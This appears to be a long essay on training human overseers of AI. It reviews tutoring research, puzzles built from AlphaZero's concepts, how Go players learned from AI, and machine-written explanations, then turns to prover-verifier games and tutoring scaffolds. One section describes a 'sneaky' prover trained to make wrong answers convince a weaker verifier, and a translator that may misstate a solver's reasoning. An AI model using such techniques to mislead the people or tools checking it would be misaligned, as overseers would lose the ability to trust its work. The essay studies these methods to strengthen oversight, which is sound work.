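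An overseer without a tutor will usually read the AI's explanation alone, so the textbook row is probably the best guide to what a tutor would add. It doesn't measure the overseer's total learning, because the people with the textbook were learning too. They also keep learning during longer programmes, so those programmes don't necessarily have larger effects. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.64 for tutoring that lasted up to seven weeks and 0.54 for longer tutoring.

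### Tests written to fit the tutor

Kulik and Fletcher looked at about 550 reports and kept 50 that compared students tutored by software with students who got ordinary teaching. The tutored students did better in 46 of the 50, and the median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. But the effect depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 in 38 evaluations that used locally written tests, which were often written to fit what the software taught, and 0.13 in nine that used standardized tests.

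Those nine were mostly large trials of one program in school mathematics, so the test may not be the only cause. But the same gap appears within a single study. An early algebra tutor raised scores by 0.99 on problem-solving tests that matched its aims and by only 0.36 on standardized multiple-choice tests.

A sceptic would say that local tests overstate how much the software teaches, since its developers or supporters may have written them. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations that tested students on items from the lessons, and they argue that standardized tests often don't measure the harder skills a tutor was designed to teach. They would like evaluators to use both kinds of test. I don't think either side is entirely right, and for an overseer the more relevant test is the one that more closely resembles the job.

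The bank's engineers need a test that matches their job, such as finding faults in real payment code. Someone who had no part in building the tutor should write it, or the engineers may learn to find only the kinds of fault the tutor tends to plant.

### Algebra students and Navy technicians

The largest trial of a tutoring system tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra, the school program mentioned earlier. John Pane and colleagues ran it in middle and high schools in seven American states, with nearly 10,000 students in the first year and about as many in the second. Kulik and Fletcher report that the program had no significant effect on standardized test scores in the first year (−0.06) and a small positive effect in the second (0.20).

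The teachers' inexperience may explain the poor first year. In a much smaller study of geometry software, students of a teacher who knew the system gained 0.96, while students of two teachers new to it did worse than ordinary classes (−0.23). The new teachers marked papers while the students worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around, helped students who were stuck and gave the others harder questions. An institution that leaves its overseers alone with an AI tutor could easily repeat the new teachers' mistake, and it shouldn't judge the method by the first year.

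The most encouraging result comes from adults learning a technical job. The Digital Tutor, a project of the American military research agency DARPA, taught Navy personnel to maintain computer systems and diagnose their faults. Two evaluations compared its students with students from a classroom course about twice as long:

| | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor course | 8 weeks, 20 people | 16 weeks, 12 people |
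| Classroom course | 17 weeks, 20 people | 35 weeks, 12 people |
| Effect size | 1.97 | 3.18 |

Both evaluations included a four-hour written test and an oral examination before a review board. In the second, teams of three also handled real requests for technical help. This work is closer to oversight than a school algebra test, because a technician has to diagnose a fault in a system somebody else built.

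Still, these are the two most extreme results among the 50 evaluations, and the groups were very small. Kulik and Fletcher calculate effect sizes by dividing by the comparison group's standard deviation. If scores varied little among Navy technicians who had all taken the same course, that would inflate the effect size, as it did for the specialists in the earlier example. Fletcher also carried out both evaluations, the second with a colleague, and the Office of Naval Research supported the review.

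The results deserve attention, but an effect of 3.18 is not a sensible forecast for other courses. A later version of Sherlock, the tutor for Air Force technicians, had a more ordinary effect of 0.85 in an evaluation with 41 people.

### Tutoring by language models

The older systems took years of expert work to build, but a language model can tutor in almost any subject straight away. The largest test described here so far is *StudentBench*, which Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues published in September 2026. They work for Handshake AI, which funded the study, and they recruited the students through the Handshake platform. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis.

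The study used questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. The 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21, and each received $50 per session whatever their score. They took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, and a few took both. After about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Then they took a second test without help. Half the participants took the two versions of the test in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like learning.

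The AI tutors taught by text chat and the human tutors by video call. The AI tutors included 13 combinations of model and settings in each subject. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or taught for the exam for at least five years. Both kinds of tutor could see the student's mistakes on the first test, but not the questions on the second.

AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, which is between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The 95% confidence interval was 4.08 to 8.21 percentage points. Human tutoring raised scores by 7.04 points more than the videos.

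The students who watched videos also improved, by 7.8 points, presumably in large part because they practiced the test and reviewed their mistakes. So more than half of the AI group's improvement would probably have happened without any tutoring. An institution that tests its overseers before and after a course, with no comparison group, would credit the course with all of their improvement.

### What "equivalent" means in StudentBench

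Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. They set a limit of 0.25 standard deviations, or 4.09 percentage points for the combined results, and counted the tutors as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within that limit. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one.

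| | AI minus human, in points | 90% interval | Limit | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

The limit for equivalence is generous, because human tutoring was worth 7.04 points and an AI tutor could provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. But the interval makes a shortfall of more than about two points unlikely. The human tutors were probably a little better at teaching verbal reasoning.

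The human side of the comparison is also small, with only 140 sessions and nine tutors in each subject. The result depends partly on how the analysis handles students who shared a tutor. An alternative analysis that grouped students by tutor, without adjusting for their first-test scores, didn't establish equivalence in either subject. But leaving out the 86 people who took both tests brought the combined difference almost to zero.

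Two other findings bear on overseers. The study detected no difference in teaching among the 12 AI tutors that covered both subjects, although some were far more capable and expensive. Being better at mathematics apparently didn't make a model better at teaching this mathematics. Among the students who started with the highest mathematics scores, the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos was uncertain. These students had less room to improve, but an overseer is also likely to start near the top of what ordinary lessons cover.

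The study can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of practice, because no group worked through problems without the tutor. In mathematics, students who got more practice problems right also gained more, about 5.6 points for every ten correct answers. Some of that may be because quicker learners both solve more problems and improve more.

In a 2025 trial, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully structured AI physics tutor did better than active learning in class. The same year, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran an exploratory trial in British classrooms, with human tutors supervising the AI, and reported that it could support students safely and effectively. That supervision worked because the human tutors knew the material, and nobody could fill that role for an overseer learning something that no person yet understands.

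### Converting points into standard deviations

It is tempting to put StudentBench beside the older reviews. Its limit of 0.25 standard deviations equals 4.09 points, so one standard deviation is

4.09 / 0.25 = 16.4 points,

and the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos is

6.15 / 16.4 = 0.38.

This looks very close to the typical effect of human tutoring. But the 16.4 points measure how much students' *gains* varied, while Kulik and Fletcher divide by how much their *scores* varied. The two can differ a lot. If scores are equally spread out before and after teaching, and r is the correlation between the two tests, then

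standard deviation of gains = standard deviation of scores × √(2(1 − r)).

When scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the gains is 0.89 times that of the scores. At a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.45 times as large, so dividing by it instead of by the standard deviation of the scores would more than double the effect size, even though no one had learned more. In StudentBench, first-test scores had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, which makes the benefit about 0.30 standard deviations.

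Even 0.30 isn't directly comparable with the older figures, because the untutored students in StudentBench watched irrelevant videos, whereas most of the older studies compared tutoring with real lessons. Ma and colleagues found a much larger average, 1.23, when they compared tutoring with no teaching. StudentBench's figure may be lower because it allowed only an hour and used a broad exam on material that many of the students had met at school. A short lesson on an unfamiliar topic, followed by a test on that topic alone, would probably produce a larger effect.

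### What to expect for overseers

A reasonable forecast for an overseer course with regular practice and feedback is a gain of a third of a standard deviation on an independent, fairly broad test. On a test that closely matches the lessons, a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations is plausible. An institution should plan on larger gains only if it can offer weeks of intensive training, as the Navy did, and has tested its own people.

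The bank's AI agent makes 20 serious faults a month, and its engineer catches 60% of them. Suppose that is the average for the bank's engineers, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An effect of a third of a standard deviation would raise the average to 65%, so seven faults would get through each month instead of eight. An effect of 0.73 would reduce that to about six. If the bank can tolerate only two, the average engineer would have to catch 90%, an improvement of 30 points or two standard deviations, which is Bloom's figure. The bank should probably change how it reviews code as well as train its engineers.

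Tutoring might well produce a large effect on a test about one new argument. An overseer who has to follow that argument resembles Anania's and Burke's pupils, who started from nothing and took a test on exactly what they had learned. But the overseer also has to judge the next argument, and the small effects on standardized tests suggest that much less of the learning would carry over.

The biggest difference is that all these trials taught material that people already understood. The AI tutors in StudentBench received the correct answers to the first test and wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. With one model, students disputed the key on about 11% of the mathematics problems they answered. Nobody checked how often the students were right, but a GRE tutor could have done so in minutes. If an AI tutor made a mistake about a proof beyond human level, the overseer might learn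 the mistake. Apart from a few experiments, such as one in which chess grandmasters studied a machine's ideas, there is little evidence about how well people learn material that no human teacher knows.

StudentBench tested people without help, but straight after the lesson, and Northcutt and colleagues did not measure whether the gains lasted for months. This is a problem because an overseer might have to use a lesson half a year later, when the software fails.

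## Finding ideas in an AI system that people can learn

When an AI system has worked out something that no person knows, the idea exists only in the numbers inside a neural network and in the moves, proofs or code the network produces. Someone has to find the idea and then check that a person could learn it. Board games are a good place to try this because programs have been stronger than the best humans at chess and Go for years and can rate a person's moves.

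### Turning a chess program's calculations into puzzles

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies, and picks the most promising move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from this program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

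They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Each layer turns a position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they studied. A direction is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

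To find a direction, they compare the sequence of moves that the search rates best with a worse sequence from the same position. At every step, the concept should score at least as high in the good sequence as in the poor one:

w · z(good) ≥ w · z(poor),

where w is the list of weights and z is the network's list of numbers. Suppose each position had only three numbers, and at one step they were (2, 5, 1) in the good sequence and (2, 1, 4) in the poor one. Weights of (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they pass. Weights of (0, 0, 1) give 1 and 4, so they fail. Many lists of weights usually pass, and the method picks the one whose weights add up to the least, ignoring their signs. This sets most of the weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. (A list of nothing but zeros would also pass, so the search has to rule it out.) Poor sequences that branch off at later moves supply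 further comparisons, which makes a meaningless direction less likely. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the researchers reverse the inequality.

Most of what this method finds isn't worth teaching, so Schut and colleagues first narrowed the search. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions probably involve ideas the program learned late in training. They also looked for layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in the human games.

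Next, the researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the remaining concepts, a short course of examples brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

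However, the students who trained on a concept also improved more on random positions. The chosen positions seem to have been good chess lessons in general, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the particular concept.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. But this filter measures what grandmasters play, and they may know ideas they seldom use.

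For each surviving concept, the researchers picked positions in which the same direction separated the good sequence from the poor one. Each position became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero's line moves the bishop to g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid. White stands better after the trade because the pawn push has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

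### What the four grandmasters learned

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players got the same set, so that the study could cover 13 concepts in all. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best sequences of moves, but without any explanation or label for the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first and third phases.

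| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. With gains on eight concepts and losses on two, it can't be lower than about 0.32. That puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the seven implied by the published figure.

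A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, although the machine students did. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may start looking for surprising moves and so find more of AlphaZero's choices without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. They could have tested it by having a few grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions between the two tests.

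Schut and colleagues claim only a proof of concept, and four people are enough for that. The result provides little evidence about weaker players, because the researchers chose world champions as the people most likely to have AlphaZero's ideas within their zone of proximal development.

The study also tested only one of an overseer's abilities, predicting what the machine will do. A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. The players wrote down their thoughts, but nobody scored whether they could explain the idea. The researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

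### What Go players learned from a stronger machine

Professional Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale since March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own best move. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

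Players might have memorized the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues checked whether play also improved where memory couldn't help. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too, as did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended line. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Players seem to have learned something more general than a list of openings.

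They also became better at trying new things. Before 2016, the move that first made a game differ from all earlier ones was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed play at the top, describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence than timing alone that AI caused the improvement after 2016. Korean players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of moves until early 2017, when a free program became available. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players gained the most.

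For most of a year after AlphaGo's victory, players could study its published games but had no comparable program of their own. They seem to have learned more once they could set up any position and see how such a program would play it, which is relevant to anyone planning to teach overseers.

Human Go players still haven't come close to catching up with AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human ratings below 3,900 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to predict results, and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. With a gap that size, the human would be expected to win about one game in 1,600.

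In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, or how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. When tension is high, a move in one corner can change the outcome in several other places. Professionals since 2016 have sustained more tension than their predecessors, and only slightly less than Leela Zero, another strong program. But the rise began after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation.

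High tension isn't the same as skill, either. Random moves and beginners' games both produce more of it than professional play. Professionals are now willing to play different kinds of positions, but they still find them hard to handle. Their error rate climbs through the middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rate stays low.

Go professionals also learn under unusually good conditions. They study full-time, and every game ends with a clear winner. Overseers have less time and may not find out for months whether they were right to approve something. The Go studies also measured how well people play, not how well they spot the machine's rare mistakes.

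### Whether written explanations add anything

Neither the grandmasters nor the Go players depended on explanations in words. The evidence is mixed on whether a good explanation would have helped.

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak system only improves its own performance. A strong one also states what it has learned in a form people can read. An ultra-strong one teaches, so that people who receive its explanation do better on new problems than people who study the same examples alone. The test is a subtraction:

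benefit = average score with explanations − average score without.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier successes with inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit rules from examples, so people can inspect its reasoning from the start. In 2018, people learned a relational task from the rules themselves. In 2021, pictures and text based on learned rules taught people to win a simple game, and in 2023 a sequence of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. These experiments also showed that an explanation can do harm when understanding it is harder than solving the problem unaided.

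Experts had to write new templates for each subject to turn those rules into explanations. Ai and colleagues tried using language models instead. A logic program learned rules for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, two coding models put the rules into plain English, and a reasoning model condensed the results. Three models then graded the explanations, and the researchers made the final choice.

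The researchers wanted to teach people to pick the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information. A test that separates one part from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits, because it will probably leave seven suspects. The same strategy works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers used those two tasks to test transfer, which is whether people could apply what they had learned to different problems.

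They recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then answered 15 questions across the three subjects. The groups did not differ significantly in any subject (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

The experts' explanations therefore failed the main test as well. But in a later analysis of the 56 people who had scored highest on the first question, readers of the expert explanations beat those who learned alone by 1.08 standard deviations on circuits, while readers of the model-written ones did no better than those who learned alone. Because the groups in this analysis averaged fewer than 20 people and the researchers tried several ways of dividing the participants, the result is only a reason to run another experiment.

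The main result doesn't show that explanations are useless. A good tutoring programme achieves a benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, and a comparison of two groups of about 40 people would miss a benefit of that size roughly two times in three. Newer models might also write better explanations than the models in this trial, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The participants could only read the explanations, whereas a model that teaches by conversation can also answer questions.

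The trial gives clearer evidence that model grades can be unreliable for quality control. The grading models preferred the model-written explanations to the expert templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. They also gave high marks to several explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious mistake that the researchers had to catch themselves. Length probably explains the gap between marks and learning. The experts stated the decision rule briefly, while the models wrote well-organized but wordy text, and the marking scheme rewarded depth and detail. An institution that uses one model to grade another's teaching materials could therefore choose longer lessons that teach less well.

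### New words for machine concepts

Some machine ideas may be hard to explain because human languages have no words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent the missing words. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". Without those words, they would have to describe the arrangement of pieces every time.

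A new word also helps keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well. They accept that such a description may exist, but point out that a word is easier to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another objection is that improved machines will think more like people. They expect the opposite once machines become superhuman, because the machines will be doing things that people don't yet know how to do.

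*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a language model a new word. A model stores every word as a list of numbers, and the researchers add one new list for the new word. They then show the model questions that end with a request for, say, a "blorp" answer, together with replies that all share some quality, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusts only the new list until the word produces replies of that kind.

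They could then ask the model what the word meant. To check the model's description, they put it in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples, and the model's own longer description closed 83%. A single synonym usually did much worse.

The model Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant one-sentence replies. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because few people would guess that it means "be brief".

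This is a problem for anyone who hopes a model will explain its own concepts. A description can pass the check because it works on the model, even if people learn nothing from it or get the wrong idea. To test whether a description teaches people, researchers would have to give it to them and see whether they could predict the model's replies.

No one in these experiments learned anything from a new word, and nearly all the concepts were ones people already have, such as flattery and brevity. For a new concept, somebody would first need a set of examples, which the AlphaZero method provides. A simple test would be to give half of a group of chess players a name for each set of puzzles and see whether they learned faster than the other half.

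### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Another approach is to train the AI to write reasoning that is easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed why this may be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

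Their remedy was a game between two models. The smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger one, the prover, is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier then trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the next round begins. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting all the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejecting every incorrect solution, however persuasive (soundness).

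By the end of this training, the model solved far more problems, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as they had judged its solutions beforehand. The researchers were surprised that a small model could stand in for a human reader. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range or as large as the prover, though better settings might have made either work.

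Training for legibility made the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid the tax by using two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, whereas their version of the older method scored 22.3%. They suggest that the older method may have scored so badly partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to follow.

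The translator also only has to preserve the answer, so it can replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument that reaches the same result. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a valid proof is valid whatever its source. People rework proofs in the same way, as the mathematician Terence Tao did in 2026 with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It matters more for an overseer who wants to predict what the solver will do next, because the translation may describe reasoning that the solver never used.

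Kirchner and colleagues state that legible output lets a reader check a solution but doesn't necessarily reveal how the model found it. Their readers were given the solution, and nobody tested afterwards whether they had become better at mathematics. This training could make an overseer's spot checks faster and give a tutor better material, but there is no evidence yet that people learn anything from it.

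### Where human concepts stop matching

One study of a chess network suggests that the parts closest to its decisions may be the hardest to put into human terms, which could limit how much of a strong system's knowledge these methods can extract. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. It tested whether simple detectors could recognize each of six ideas that chess players use, such as control of the centre, from the activity in four of the network's 18 layers. The best detectors were right 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but only 50–65% of the time by layer 15. If half the positions contain the idea, guessing scores 50%.

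Lomasov and colleagues then used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorized openings are useless. Detectors trained on ordinary chess became less accurate. For example, accuracy at recognizing a knight on a strong advanced square fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies heavily on familiar patterns and that its later layers process positions in an "alien" way.

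The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A late layer has to choose a move, and it may drop information about the centre once that information is no longer needed. The information might also remain in a form that the detectors can't read. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

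People can also learn ideas that match human concepts poorly. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, and the grandmasters still improved on eight of the 13. But the players studied these concepts through puzzles, without names or explanations. If other systems are similar, overseers will often have to learn those systems' newest ideas from examples too.

Extraction also depends on being able to tell good continuations from poor ones. AlphaZero's search ranks them reliably. Without that ranking, the method would have no inequality to satisfy, and the puzzles would have no solutions to show learners. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject an invalid step but can't determine which of two valid steps is more promising. For a hospital's staffing plan or a company's strategy, the only available ranking may be the AI's own judgment. The method could still find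 a direction that separates the plans the AI rates highly from the rest, and people might learn to recognize it, but they would be learning the AI's preferences, whether or not those were right.

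## Giving help while the overseer works

When an engineer gets stuck on a line in an AI agent's argument, a tutor can explain it, give a hint, ask a question, or wait. Explaining is quick, but the engineer may need another explanation next week. Waiting leaves the engineer to work it out, but they may give up or settle on a wrong reading.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on the Cognitive Tutors, called this choice the assistance dilemma. They asked how a teacher or program should balance giving and withholding help so that people learn the most. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this question as central to the dispute in education between direct instruction and drill, and discovery. According to LearnLab, neither side is likely to win, because the best amount of help depends on what the learner already knows and what they are trying to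 learn.

Giving too much help and giving too little both work badly. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children who gained most had tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and asked the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The finding is only a correlation, so the children who learned quickly may have been easier to help well.

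Withholding help can also fail, and Hou and colleagues collect several examples. Pupils who had an AI that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to work. In another trial, students rated a tutor that asked questions as less helpful than direct help, and they learned no more from it. Letting people struggle first can help, but only if someone later pulls their attempts together and resolves the confusion.

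Learners' stated preferences are also a poor guide. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays by secondary-school students in Switzerland. Twenty-six of the students described an AI that would support their thinking, for example by asking questions and withholding the solution. But when 885 students in a different study could turn off such restrictions, half of them did. An overseer with a deadline would probably turn them off too.

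### Making the task simpler and making the learner face the difficulty

The learning scientist Brian Reiser divided help into two kinds. Structuring simplifies a task so that the learner can act. For an engineer reviewing payment code, the tutor might hide the files that a change doesn't affect. Problematizing makes the learner face a difficulty they might have overlooked, such as two refunds arriving at the same time.

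Structuring a task makes it simpler for the learner, but too much structuring may remove the difficulty the learner needed to notice. An AI's polished explanation of its own work is nearly all structuring. It puts the steps in order and supplies the reasons, so the reader has little left to decide.

Help of either kind can come during real work. *Scaffolding* (Reiser and Tabak, 2013) uses the example of learning to ride a bicycle. A child could practise balancing, pedalling and steering separately, but might then struggle to combine them. Training wheels let the child ride from the start by taking care of the balancing. By the same reasoning, an engineer should review complete changes from the first day, with the tutor handling some of the checks, instead of practising each check separately. The drawback is that the engineer has to manage several new skills at once.

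The research behind Reiser's distinction was stronger on design than on results. Pea, commenting on the 2004 journal issue in which the distinction appeared, was struck that none of the articles reported measurements of fading or transfer.

Hou and colleagues use the distinction to separate how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner must decide before the tutor does it. A tutor can do more of the work without the learner deciding less, though people often assume otherwise. For example, a tutor could write an entire program for a learner who has already settled every decision in it. They therefore propose keeping the learner's share of the decisions constant and letting the tutor's share of the work vary.

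### Worked examples and explaining to oneself

A worked example is a problem with its solution written out in full. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared students who studied worked algebra examples with students who practised by solving problems. The students who studied examples spent much less time doing so, and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

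According to *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, many studies found that worked examples help, especially for novices. Solving a problem takes attention that a beginner needs for learning the method, and an example frees some of it. People need less of this guidance as they learn more. An overseer can be an expert programmer and still a novice at a new kind of argument, so job titles are a poor basis for deciding who gets examples.

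A worked example for an overseer could be an old AI argument with a known fault, along with an account of how a reviewer found it. Teachers also use solutions with wrong steps for students to find and fix, which is closer to the overseer's job.

Learners can read an example as passively as any other explanation, so teachers ask them to explain each step to themselves. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues had 14 eighth graders do this after every line of a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. The explainers improved more, and those who explained most understood the material best. The study was small, and explaining every line may take longer than rereading, so extra time could account for part of the gain. VanLehn also reports a later study by Chi and colleagues in which college students worked through a text on the heart with a tutor. Students who participated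 more in the conversation scored higher afterwards, though students who understood more may have had more to say.

An overseer could use the same technique by writing down why a line follows before reading the AI's explanation. Somebody still has to check what the overseer writes, because people can give themselves convincing explanations for false steps.

### The contingent shift rule in CoMeT

Under Wood's contingent shift rule, a tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The rule assumes the tutor can watch the learner try. A chat program receives only what the learner types or submits, so its designers have to define failure, success and each level of help. Hou and colleagues did this in CoMeT, a tutoring system for beginning programmers.

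People first divide each task into decision points, the choices on which the program depends. In a bus-fare calculator, one might be whether a surcharge applies at exactly nine o'clock. CoMeT then tracks two things separately. The first is the set of decisions that are still open, which shrinks as the learner settles them:

U(next) = U(now) − c,

where U is the set of open decisions and c contains any the learner has just settled. The second is the current level of help, or rung, r:

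- r(next) = 1 if the learner took up the last round of help
- r(next) = r + 1 if the tutor gave help and the learner did not take it up
- r(next) = r in all other cases

The rung determines what the tutor may do:

| Rung | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where its answer can be found |
| 2 | Asks the same question again, with a specific hint |
| 3 | Works through a smaller parallel case and asks the learner to apply it |
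| Above 3 | Gives its own answer to that one decision and moves on |

Wood's tutors stepped down one level at a time, but CoMeT goes straight back to the first rung. It also moves the demonstration to a parallel case, so the learner still has to make the actual decision. The tutor answers simple factual questions without changing the rung. Requests for hints and demands for the finished code count towards the same total, so learners can't reset it by changing how they ask.

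Once the tutor has revealed the answer to a decision, it never asks the learner about that decision again, because Hou and colleagues worry that learners would see such questions as a ritual. Not asking again is sensible while someone is trying to finish a program, but an overseer who was given the answer should later face a similar decision without help.

The published algorithm also has a gap. It returns the rung to 1 only when the learner takes up help, not after giving away an answer. Learners who stay passive after the first plain answer would therefore get the answer to each later decision immediately while they remain passive.

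### The experiment with three tutors

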